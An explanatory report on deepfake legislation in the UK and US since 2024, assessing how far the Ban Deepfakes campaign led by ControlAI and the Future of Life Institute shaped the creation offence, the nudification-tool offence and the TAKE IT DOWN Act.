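# Deepfake laws since 2024 and the influence of the Ban Deepfakes campaign

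## What the campaign asked for and what it says it achieved

A deepfake is a convincing image, video or voice recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. Most deepfake videos online are pornographic, and almost all of those depict women. Others imitate a politician or show a celebrity endorsing a fraudulent investment. Since 2024, the United Kingdom has made it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake, the United States has given online platforms a deadline for removing intimate ones, and the European Union has written labelling duties into its AI Act.

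The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, a coalition of advocacy groups, started in the winter of 2023–24, before any of these laws had passed. It wanted everyone involved in making or spreading deepfakes to be legally liable, and it differed from others in including the companies that develop the AI models. Many people already wanted to punish those who make and share deepfakes, so a law that also covered developers would be much stronger evidence of the campaign's influence than a law that punishes only makers and sharers.

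### Who ran it

Two organisations each claim a leading role in the campaign. ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly on the risks from very advanced AI, writes in *Campaign against Deepfakes* that it "spearheaded" the global coalition, and dates its work from December 2023 to June 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based AI policy organisation, writes in *Combatting Deepfakes* that "we launched" the campaign in February 2024, and lists ControlAI among the supporters.

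The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. ControlAI was already lobbying UK politicians when the coalition went public in February, and FLI continued campaigning in the United States after ControlAI had moved on to other work. The singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance joined in August 2024, as Cumming (2024) announced for FLI in *ARA and Annie Lennox speak out on deepfakes*. FLI was still speaking for the campaign that October, when Cumming (2024) described FLI in *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* as "one of the founding members", a more modest description than "we launched".

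The coalition's broad membership included women's rights groups (the National Organization for Women, Equality Now), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the student movement Encode Justice, the children's charity Plan International, a group called Christian Partnership, and AI researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. ControlAI describes the coalition as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". Many of these organisations had their own reasons to care about deepfakes and also lobbied in their own names, which makes it hard to separate the campaign's work from its members'. For instance, SAG-AFTRA celebrated the introduction of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US removal law, in *Ongoing fight AI protections makes waves Capitol Hill and beyond*, but did so as a union and not as part of a coalition.

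ControlAI's motives were mixed. Gabriel Alfour, who designed the group's later campaign on superintelligence, wrote in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that ControlAI began with "short-lived campaigns", including the one on deepfakes, partly to get its funding going. One commenter under the post called the deepfakes campaign misleading, said its statistics were cherry-picked and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge. The complaint about statistics has some merit, because the campaign's favourite figure, a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud in one year, comes from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. The guess about purpose is harder to assess, though it would help explain why a group worried about advanced AI focused so heavily on the developers.

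### The supply chain and the three demands

*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), ControlAI's policy paper of February 2024, sets out the proposal most fully. It starts from the premise that a few companies can build the technology and billions of people can use it, and it follows a deepfake through four stages.

1. A model developer trains the AI model. Their examples include OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI, as well as the makers of specialised face-swapping software such as DeepFaceLab.
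2. A model provider gives people access to the model. This is often the developer again, but it can be a site that hosts other people's code, such as GitHub, or a forum such as MrDeepFakes, which offered models to people making non-consensual pornography.
3. A computing provider, such as Amazon Web Services, rents out the processors on which developers train models and on which large services run them.
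4. A creator makes the deepfake. This takes no programming skill, and with some apps less than thirty seconds.

A provider's control over how people use its tool depends largely on how it gives access. OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E on its own servers and let users send requests through an interface (an API), so it could log what people asked for, refuse some requests and close accounts. DeepFaceLab's users download the software and run it at home, so its makers can't monitor them or take the software back.

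Miotti and Wasil derive three demands from this. First, governments should make it a crime to create or disseminate a deepfake, and let victims sue for damages. Second, governments should hold model developers liable for negligence. A developer would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to stop its model from producing deepfakes, that users could not easily bypass those steps, and that the training data contained no illegal material. Third, governments should hold model and computing providers liable for negligence if they fail to monitor users, detect those trying to make deepfakes and cut them off. A company would be liable only for deepfakes it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent.

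The precedents come from other industries. Makers of satellite-navigation chips must make them stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can build them into weapons. Banks must verify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Miotti and Wasil also point to LAION-5B, a huge image dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The organisation behind it withdrew the dataset, though no law required it to.

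They then apply the scheme to real cases. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a fake Joe Biden voice telling them not to vote in the primary. They argue that only the caller was at risk under existing law, but that under their scheme a company whose service had produced the voice would also face a lawsuit if it had neglected to monitor its users.

In this example, Miotti and Wasil assume that under their scheme malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through an API. That would mean an end to freely downloadable models that can make deepfakes, a much bigger step than "reasonable steps" suggests. They concede that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it, and that some people run models on their own hardware. The duty on computing providers would not reach those people.

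ControlAI defines deepfakes as voices, images or videos made with AI without consent "that a reasonable person would mistake as real". The reasonable-person test keeps satire and memes legal, and the consent requirement does the same for actors who license their likeness. Miotti and Wasil reject watermarking as a solution partly because pornography injures the woman it depicts even when a label says it is fake, but their own definition seems to exclude openly labelled fakes that fool nobody. They would accept watermarks alongside other measures but never as a substitute for regulation, a position that differs somewhat from the EU's labelling approach.

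### The open letter

On 21 February 2024 several hundred researchers and public figures published an open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024). It is easy to confuse with the campaign, especially because ControlAI had published a statement of its own demands under the same title, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), three weeks earlier. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the letter. The organisers' press release, PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024), lists FLI and ControlAI only among the groups that promoted the letter by email. But the letter and ControlAI's statement both call on governments to "impose obligations throughout the supply chain", so the two efforts were at least in close contact.

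The signatories made three demands of their own:

1. Criminalise deepfake child pornography fully, even where the children are fictional.
2. Set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly facilitates their spread.
3. Require software developers and distributors to prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if users can too easily circumvent the safeguards.

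The letter is narrower than the ControlAI paper in that it does not specifically address computing providers and limits criminal penalties to people who act knowingly. It is wider in that it includes a demand about fictional children, which none of ControlAI's three demands covers. Anna Tong of Reuters counted more than 400 signatories on the first morning, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported over 850, and the total eventually reached 1,655.

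### The law in early 2024

ControlAI told the public that no laws were "effectively targeting" the creation and circulation of deepfakes, but in its policy paper Miotti and Wasil called the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 "a strong start". The Act had already made it a crime to share an intimate deepfake without consent, by amending the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes. It also required social media companies to deal with illegal content or face fines of up to 10% of global revenue. However, Durham University's *Changing the law on explicit deepfakes* (2025) explains that a person who made a sexual deepfake and kept it to themselves still committed no offence.

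The UK government also introduced a Criminal Justice Bill in November 2023, a month before ControlAI dates the start of its campaign. Miotti and Wasil thought that the bill's provisions on equipment for making intimate images might apply to suppliers of AI tools. They objected that prosecutors might have to prove intent, and that a supplier could say it intended only consensual uses.

In the United States, no federal law dealt specifically with deepfakes, and most states had no law against sexual deepfakes. New Jersey had none, and when more than thirty girls at a high school there learned in October 2023 that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them, it was unclear which laws applied. Before the campaign's public launch, two proposals in Congress, the NO FAKES Act (a draft of October 2023) and the NO AI FRAUD Act (January 2024), would already have made companies as well as individuals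 liable for unauthorised digital replicas of people. ControlAI's campaign added a general duty of care that extended to model developers and computing providers.

### What ControlAI lists as its achievements

ControlAI lists four achievements. It says it built a group of 64 UK legislators who publicly endorse its policy and its goal of banning deepfakes across the supply chain, and won a motion in the Scottish Parliament supporting it by name. It also says it led the coalition and developed "shovel-ready policy", meaning the policy report and draft bills for the UK and the US. It does not claim that any law passed because of its work.

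The support of 64 legislators is the most substantial item. They came from across the parties and from the devolved legislatures as well as Westminster. One was Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, who later drafted the proposal behind the UK's creation offence with the law professor Clare McGlynn. The short *Campaign Statement* they signed asks for liability to cover "production and dissemination" and for those who produce deepfake technology to be held accountable. It does not mention negligence or computing providers, so a legislator who wanted only a creation offence could sign it in good faith. On the same page, ControlAI offered its draft amendment and draft bill to any MP willing to put them forward, so at that stage it was still looking for someone to do so.

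The Scottish motion is closer to the policy paper. Stewart (2024), in *ControlAI Campaign*, asked the UK government to consider criminalising those who make or spread deepfakes and "holding model developers and computer and service providers liable for negligence". Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party member who also appears among ControlAI's supporters, lodged the motion on 29 February 2024, and eighteen colleagues backed it. Two days earlier, the Scottish politics magazine *Holyrood* had run a sponsored article by ControlAI's policy analyst, Toura (2024), *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy*. ControlAI can fairly say that its wording reached a parliament. The motion doesn't show that the wording reached a government, because a motion like this records the opinion of the members who sign it and binds nobody. A second motion, McNeill (2024), *Deepfakes and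 Intimate Image-based Abuse*, also backed the ControlAI campaign and had 22 supporters, but it fell without effect and is not on ControlAI's list.

The organisers have claimed little more since. In its review of 2024, the Future of Life Institute said it was proud of the coalition it had "brought together" but claimed nothing further. ControlAI's list of media coverage includes the UK government's announcement of April 2024 that it would criminalise the creation of deepfakes, but ControlAI does not claim credit for it. An earlier version of *Campaign against Deepfakes* gave the campaign's end date as "Present". ControlAI later changed this to June 2024 but left the list of achievements unchanged. By then the page also listed a campaign that had begun in March 2025, after the UK government had accepted Owen and McGlynn's proposal.

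That restraint is mild evidence against a large role, because advocacy groups usually claim credit for their successes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another AI policy group, writes in *Success stories* that "our advocacy ensured" the TAKE IT DOWN Act's passage through both chambers. But ControlAI had turned to superintelligence by 2025 and may have had little interest in revisiting an old campaign.

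Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the campaign. The closest is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 study by lgonza and a co-author, who declare a conflict of interest. It covers only ControlAI's lobbying of UK politicians on superintelligence. They write that ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024. This is odd because ControlAI had signed up 64 legislators earlier that year, and two of the MPs mentioned in the study, John McDonnell and Alex Sobel, had been on the deepfakes list.

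### Four tests of influence

There is no evaluation to rely on, so evidence of the campaign's influence has to come from the laws themselves and how they came about. One test is whether the campaign made a demand before lawmakers settled on the corresponding provision, which may have happened long before the law passed. This test can rule out influence but cannot establish it.

Another test is whether the text of a law matches the campaign's demand. A negligence duty on model developers or computing providers would be strong evidence of influence, because that demand is nearly unique to the campaign. A crime of creating or sharing sexual deepfakes would be weaker evidence, since many others were asking for one.

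The most direct evidence of the campaign's influence would be lawmakers crediting it in debates, explanatory documents or interviews, although politicians forget some of their sources and thank others out of courtesy.

The hardest thing for the campaign to show is that the law would probably not have passed without it. ControlAI reported from the campaign's own polling that 86% of people in the UK supported a ban on deepfakes. With that much public support, and with bills already before Parliament and Congress, the measure may have passed with little help from the campaign.

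## United Kingdom: the creation offence and the record of who brought it about

The UK is the best place to look for lawmakers crediting the campaign. Peers shaped its creation offence in House of Lords debates, where they thanked the people who had helped them. The offence changed a great deal between the first announcement and the final Act, so readers can see whose arguments won.

### From a lost bill to Baroness Owen's amendment

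On 16 April 2024, two months after the campaign's public launch, the Conservative government announced that it would make it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult, even if the maker never shared it. Ministers said in the UK Government's *Government cracks down on ‘deepfakes’ creation* (2024) that they would add the offence to the Criminal Justice Bill, and the House of Commons agreed to the clause on 15 May. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Report Stage Decisions)* (2024), the offence would have been punishable only by a fine, and prosecutors would have had to prove that the creator meant to cause the victim alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for someone's sexual gratification.

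The law professor Clare McGlynn warned in the BBC's *Creating sexually explicit deepfakes to become a criminal offence* that the need to prove intention could create loopholes. Someone who made an image as a joke, or to try out an app, could deny both motives. The clause never became law, because the July 2024 election came before Parliament had passed the bill.

Labour won that election with a manifesto promise to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but its ministers planned to wait for their own crime bill. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in September 2024. Individual legislators can propose such bills, but they rarely pass without government support. Her bill covered taking, creating and soliciting intimate images without consent, and let courts order their deletion.

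Owen explained the origin of the solicitation offence when peers debated the bill on 13 December (Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). A woman known as Jodie had discovered that someone she considered her best friend was posting her private Instagram pictures on forums and asking strangers to turn them into pornography. A law against creation alone would not have covered that person, who could have asked someone in another country to make the images.

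Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister, declined to back the bill and promised government legislation later in the session. On 22 January 2025 he tabled a clause for the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government measure already before the Lords. It repeated the Conservative clause of 2024 almost word for word, including the two motives and the fine.

Six days later he abandoned it. Owen had tabled a rival amendment based on consent, and House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne of Ladyton as co-signatories. On 28 January, Ponsonby told peers that ministers now agreed with "this consent-based approach" and that the new offence would have no additional intent element, according to the debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025).

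The new government text still left out solicitation. Owen pressed further amendments on 5 February, and the Lords defeated the government twice, once by 302 votes to 132, according to the Northern Times' *Lords inflict two defeats on Government over new deepfake porn offence*. By May ministers had agreed a position with her. The bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025.

### What section 138 makes illegal

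Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* adds two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. They apply in England and Wales.

A person commits the creation offence if they intentionally make a purported intimate image of an adult who does not consent, and do not reasonably believe that the adult consents. The image must look like a photograph or film of the adult in an intimate state, which covers sexual acts and intimate parts of the body that are exposed or covered only by underwear. A retouched version of a genuine intimate photograph counts only if the edit adds a person or something intimate that the original did not show. The offence no longer depends on the creator's motive.

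The other offence is requesting such an image. It applies whether or not anyone makes the image and wherever the recipient of the request is. The request can go to a particular person or be open to anyone, as on a forum, and accepting someone's offer to make an image can count as a request.

Suppose a man uploads a picture of a clothed colleague to a chatbot and asks for a nude version, and the chatbot refuses. He has not committed the creation offence, because there is no image. If he made the request in a public post on a social media site, he has very probably committed the request offence, since other people could see and answer it. If he typed it in a private chat, his liability is less certain. Under the Act, a request must be directed or available to a "person", and a chatbot is not a person. A prosecutor could argue that the request went to the company behind the chatbot, because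 companies count as persons in English law, but a court might not agree. If the chatbot had produced the image, the prosecutor could charge him with creating it and would not need to rely on the request offence.

In none of these versions does section 138 impose any duty on the company to stop him. It punishes only makers and requesters.

Anyone charged with either offence can avoid conviction by proving they had a reasonable excuse. Lord Pannick, a barrister who supported Owen, told the Lords he could not think of an excuse that would apply where the creator had no reasonable belief in consent. Ministers kept the defence but must review how it works and publish the results by February 2028, within two years of the offences taking effect.

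Only magistrates' courts can try these offences. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both, and courts can also take away the images and the devices that hold them. Magistrates normally cannot hear a case that begins more than six months after the offence, which would have prevented a prosecution if a woman discovered a deepfake a year later. Owen wanted the time limit to run from when the victim found out. Under the Act, prosecutors have six months from when they have enough evidence, but never more than three years from the offence, even if the victim finds the image later.

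### Grok and the start date

After Royal Assent, section 138 could come into force only once a minister signed commencement regulations. Ministers signed four sets during 2025, all for other parts of the Act.

Around the turn of the year, people began using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to undress women and children in photographs. On 15 January 2026 Alex Davies-Jones, the minister for victims, signed the regulations for section 138. In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (Davies-Jones, 2026), she told the chair of the Commons Justice Committee that the issue had drawn "intense public concern in recent weeks". The offences took effect on 6 February, almost eight months after Royal Assent.

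The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026), which had campaigned for the law with Jodie, said the delay had caused avoidable harm. In the same statement, it attributed three million sexualised images to Grok and put the number of women and children victimised at three million. Both figures could be right only if almost every image showed a different person. The coalition also pointed out that the new law might not have covered the most popular request on Grok, to put a woman in a bikini, because a plain bikini picture may not count as intimate.

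The scandal explains the timing far better than any campaign does. Scotland still had no creation offence of its own. *Scottish Government proposes criminalising intimate deepfake creation* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ministers there opened a consultation in February 2026, two years after Kevin Stewart's motion in support of ControlAI.

### Who persuaded the government

The best evidence of the campaign's influence is the list of politicians who supported it. All four peers who signed the amendment of January 2025 are on ControlAI's list. So are Baroness Morgan, a former cabinet minister who spoke for Owen's amendment, and Jess Phillips, who became a Home Office minister after the election. The list is undated, but it includes MPs such as Anna Firth and Mick Whitley, who left the Commons in July 2024, so most of the supporters probably signed before Owen introduced her bill.

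This shows that ControlAI had reached the right people, but not that it changed their minds, since politicians who already cared about deepfakes were the most likely to sign. Morgan, for example, had worked on intimate images during the passage of the Online Safety Act, before the campaign existed.

One supporter, Clement-Jones, seems to have used the campaign's language in Parliament. On 8 May 2024, he asked whether the law should hold to account not only those who create deepfake content and "facilitate its spread", but also "those who enable the production of deepfakes with software" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The campaign also used the phrase "facilitate its spread".

 

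The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the government was not considering a ban on off-the-shelf AI software, though it might act against purpose-built criminal tools.

The campaign's ideas also resembled some circulating around Labour. In March 2024 Labour Together, a think tank close to the party's leadership, proposed duties on AI developers similar to the campaign's, a month after Miotti and Wasil published theirs. ControlAI lists a *Guardian* story from that month about Labour considering a ban on nudification tools. The dates are consistent with influence, but two groups working on the same problem could easily have reached similar answers. The manifesto promise that ministers later cited covered only the creation of explicit deepfakes.

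The people who changed the law credited others rather than ControlAI. The government's April 2024 press release quoted an editor at *GLAMOUR* magazine and Cally Jane Beech, a former *Love Island* contestant and victim of deepfake abuse, but did not mention ControlAI. *GLAMOUR* had surveyed its readers about deepfakes and brought Beech and McGlynn to a roundtable in Parliament.

In December 2024, Owen thanked McGlynn and several charities and campaigns: Refuge, the Revenge Porn Helpline, #MyImageMyChoice, #NotYourPorn, the End Violence Against Women Coalition and Jodie's campaign. She gave a similar list in February 2025, with *GLAMOUR* added, and neither list included ControlAI.

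In *Victory for Consent-Based Deepfake Abuse Law*, McGlynn (2025) writes that she helped draft the amendments and that her briefing helped persuade the government. Durham University says much the same. Both have an interest in claiming credit, but Hansard supports their account. On 28 January, Browne read aloud from McGlynn's briefing and called the passage "overwhelmingly persuasive", and the government dropped its motive test the same day.

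In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, who had also supported the deepfakes campaign, thanked ControlAI in the Lords for helping him prepare a speech on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Peers do therefore sometimes thank lobby groups that specialise in AI, which makes ControlAI's absence from Owen's thanks more telling.

Both main parties had also promised a creation offence by the summer of 2024, so some version of it would probably have passed anyway. But it was still undecided whether the offence would depend on consent and cover requests, and the evidence suggests that Owen, McGlynn and Jodie brought about the outcome on both points.

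### The 2026 Act and the makers of tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* comes closer to supply-chain liability. Section 99 makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a nudification tool, with a maximum sentence of three years. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service. Company directors who consent to the offence are also guilty. The offence also covers British companies acting abroad.

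The main test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for use in generating purported intimate images. The maker of an app advertised as able to undress women plainly meets that test, as does someone who retrains a freely available image model for the purpose. The original model's developer probably does not, because people use general-purpose image generators for many other things.

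The phrase "all the circumstances" is open to some argument. If a company knew that large numbers of people were using its chatbot to undress women and kept offering the feature, a prosecutor might argue that it was supplying a nudification tool. The company would then have to prove that it had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. This standard is similar to the campaign's demand that developers show they took reasonable precautions, and if anything stricter. But the campaign wanted the duty to apply to every developer whose model could make deepfakes, including fraudulent and political ones. Section 99 applies only to intimate images, and only if the tool meets the reasonable-person test.

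The Act does less to meet the campaign's demands on hosts and computing providers. A website that unknowingly stores a user's nudification tool commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly after learning what it is. The campaign wanted hosts to monitor actively, but this exemption lets them wait until they learn of a tool. A company that only rents out processors would not normally be making or supplying the tool.

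In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that the offence would capture "apps, websites, AI models, bots and more", but that its targets were those who design and supply such tools and profit from the distress they cause. This is close to the distinction Camrose made in 2024 between purpose-built tools and off-the-shelf software.

Hanson and Levitt attributed the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led a review of online pornography. Bertin is not on ControlAI's list. The bill already contained a similar offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images, which ministers could use as a model.

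Parliament considered going further by making chatbot developers criminally liable, but chose a milder measure. On 18 March 2026, the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content (the law firm RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026). The offence would have applied directly to general-purpose developers. The Commons rejected it in April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). The final Act instead prepares the way for bringing chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026).

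The 2026 Act also requires platforms to take down a reported intimate image within 48 hours, the same deadline as in the United States, and to prevent people from uploading it again. The wording in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take the content down, so a single missed image would not necessarily put a platform in breach. The End Violence Against Women Coalition had called in February for 48-hour takedown orders. ControlAI's three demands did not include a removal deadline.

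### Enforcement

The nudification offence took effect on 29 June 2026. The law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only certain provisions started that day, and it is unclear whether the removal duty has begun. The creation offence has been in force for ten months and the nudification offence for five, so the number of convictions would not yet show much about how well either works.

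Enforcement already faces some obstacles. A person who makes a deepfake and keeps it private may never be discovered, and the three-year limit runs regardless. The domestic abuse charity Refuge (2024) raised concerns about policing and enforcement on the day of the original announcement. Many tools and websites operate from abroad, where British police have little power, and the End Violence Against Women Coalition wants the authorities to block sites that refuse to comply.

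Victims also have few ways to get help outside the criminal courts. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, supervises platforms' systems but does not handle individual complaints. The coalition has asked for civil orders against perpetrators and platforms, and for a new commission to take victims' reports and help them get images removed. In February 2026 ministers proposed that creating and requesting such images become "priority offences" under the Act, which would oblige platforms to look for the images before anyone reports them.

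## United States: the laws compared with the campaign's proposals

In May 2024, as part of the campaign, FLI reviewed eight deepfake bills then before Congress and drafted amendments to seven. Several of the amendments would have made AI developers liable. A year later Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is still the main federal law on deepfakes.

### A crime of publishing and a duty to remove

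The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person online. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are images made or altered with AI or other software so that a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones.

For an image of an adult, real or fake, a prosecutor must show that the person had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. For a real image, the prosecutor must also show that the publisher had reason to know the person expected privacy when it was taken. For a fake, which has no such moment, the prosecutor must instead show that the person did not consent to its publication. If the victim is under 18, the prosecutor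 needs to prove only that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to gratify someone sexually. Images that count as child pornography remain covered by older, harsher laws.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same penalties, while threatening to publish a forgery carries slightly lower ones.

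Making a deepfake is not a crime under the Act. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop would commit an offence in England but not under the Act. The Act's definition of a forgery resembles ControlAI's definition of a deepfake, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because the reasonable-person test is common throughout the law.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. The victim, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that the victim did not consent to its publication.

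The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act gives victims no right to sue the platform.

### The objection to 48 hours

Free-speech advocates fear that people will misuse the removal process and that platforms will take down lawful material (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act gives platforms a reason to do so, because they risk a penalty if they leave a reported image up but are immune from claims if they remove a lawful image in good faith. They have two days to decide, so the safe course is to remove almost anything reported. The Act sets no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest its removal.

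The removal duty also lacks some of the limits on the crime. For example, posting a photograph of a topless protester would probably not be a crime, because she undressed in public. She could still ask the platform to remove it, and could truthfully write that she had not consented to its publication.

Donald Trump added to the worry in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The law covers only intimate images, so it would not help him remove ordinary criticism, but people could still send removal requests that don't qualify.

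The sponsors replied that they had drafted the bill narrowly, and pointed to the reasonable-person test for fakes. A coalition of supporters called its protections "narrowly scoped to respect the First Amendment", according to The Hill's *Advocacy groups urge House panel to pass anti-deepfake porn bill*. Narrow drafting is a better defence of the criminal offence than of the removal duty. On removal, the sponsors can point out that requests need a signed statement and that platforms need only "reasonably comply", but neither would stop someone willing to lie in a request.

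### Enforcement so far

The FTC has mostly sent letters. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman reminded fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations (FTC, 2026). The agency then warned twelve companies offering nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request the removal of images on their sites (FTC, 2026).

Those warnings are the closest the Act has come to regulating the makers of deepfake technology, but they concern the images the companies host, not the tools they supply. A company could apparently comply by adding a removal form and keep selling its software. In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act.

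In April 2026, James Strahler, an Ohio man who had harassed several women with real and fake sexual images, became the first person convicted of the Act's criminal offence. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September, but he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and those crimes probably account for most of the sentence.

Strahler used more than 100 AI models, according to *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Rep. Salazar's office, 2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave his victims no legal claim against the models' developers.

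### The clause that FLI wanted

Future of Life Institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) would have given victims such a claim. The clearest example is its amendment to the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, a bill by the New York Democrat Joe Morelle. The bill already let a victim sue anyone who shared a sexual deepfake of her while knowing that she had not consented, or recklessly disregarding whether she had. FLI added a right to sue the developer or provider of an AI system on two conditions:

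1. Someone had used the system to create, alter or distribute the image.
2. The developer or provider had "intentionally or negligently failed to implement reasonable measures to prevent such use".

If a student used an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate and posted it, the classmate could sue the student under Morelle's bill, though the student may have no money. Under FLI's version, she could also sue the company behind the generator, without having to prove that it knew about her or wanted anyone to make such pictures. She would have a strong case if the generator had no filter and produced the image from a plain request. But if the student had spent days defeating well-designed safeguards, the company could argue that its measures were reasonable.

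FLI's clause is similar to ControlAI's proposal of three months earlier, but milder. It seems to require the victim to prove negligence, whereas Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on the developer. It also leaves out computing providers.

Some of FLI's other amendments were tougher. The NO AI FRAUD Act would have made companies liable for tools whose "primary purpose or function" was to copy particular people's voices or likenesses. FLI objected that this would miss general-purpose generators, and proposed covering any tool that could make such a copy "without extraordinary effort". This wording could have covered most of the leading image and voice models. FLI also wanted several labelling bills to require every AI-generated file to carry the name of the model and its developer, so that victims would know whom to hold responsible.

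The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no similar provisions. It punishes people who publish images or threaten to, and regulates platforms that host them. A developer who takes no precautions does not break the Act just because someone else misuses the model.

The bill's sponsors almost certainly knew of the idea. María Elvira Salazar, the Florida Republican who led the bill in the House, had introduced the NO AI FRAUD Act. Amy Klobuchar, its Democratic sponsor in the Senate, was also a sponsor of two other bills that FLI wanted to amend.

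The Act may leave developers out partly to keep the support of large technology companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and X all backed it, according to Capitol Releases, and they would probably have resisted a bill that let victims sue them for what users did with their models.

### How the bill passed and who got the credit

Klobuchar and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, about five weeks after FLI's brief. The Senate passed it unanimously that December. House leaders then put the bill in a year-end spending package, which collapsed after Elon Musk attacked it. The National Consumers League blamed Musk for the delay in *NCL urges swift passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The Senate passed the bill again on 13 February 2025, the House followed on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

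Cruz gave the credit to victims. The witnesses at a hearing eight days after he introduced the bill were Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, two high-school students who had been depicted in deepfakes; Berry's mother; and the anti-exploitation advocate Andrea Powell (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-731*, 2024). In a statement published by Capitol Releases when the bill passed the Senate in 2025, Cruz praised the victims who had "courageously" come forward. Melania Trump joined a roundtable with victims that March to press the House to vote, and the FTC's chairman later thanked her for her dedication.

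Other organisations led the lobbying. RAINN, the largest US organisation against sexual violence, coordinated a letter from 24 groups in 2024. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children led another in April 2025, with more than 185 signatories (Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*).

Several members of the Ban Deepfakes coalition supported the bill under their own names. The National Organization for Women (NOW) and SAG-AFTRA signed RAINN's letter, and Plan International USA signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act Coalition Support Letter* (2025). Encode, formerly Encode Justice, helped organise another letter to a House committee. These members helped the bill, but the law they asked Congress to pass lacked the developer liability that distinguished the campaign.

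The two efforts overlapped in NOW's work. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote in summer 2024 that its members had lobbied Congress that May for Morelle's bill and the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. NOW did this lobbying on its own, but on 30 July it held an online discussion with the campaign, with Morelle and Powell among the speakers (NOW's *Deepfakes Are a Form of Violence Against Women*).

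The event took place the day before a Senate committee voted on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Landon Klein, FLI's director of US policy, used the event to argue that it was "also critical that the developers of this technology face some accountability". The committee unanimously approved the bill, which did not make developers liable.

The campaign's central demand found some support in the House that autumn, when Morelle and Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, both said that developers should be "held liable", as Cumming reported for FLI. Morelle had heard Klein make the same argument two months earlier, so the campaign may well have influenced what he said. This is the best American evidence that a lawmaker took up the demand, but it did not lead to a law. LaTurner left Congress in January 2025.

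### The bills that FLI tried to amend

None of the bills in FLI's brief has become law. All of them expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, though members have reintroduced some since.

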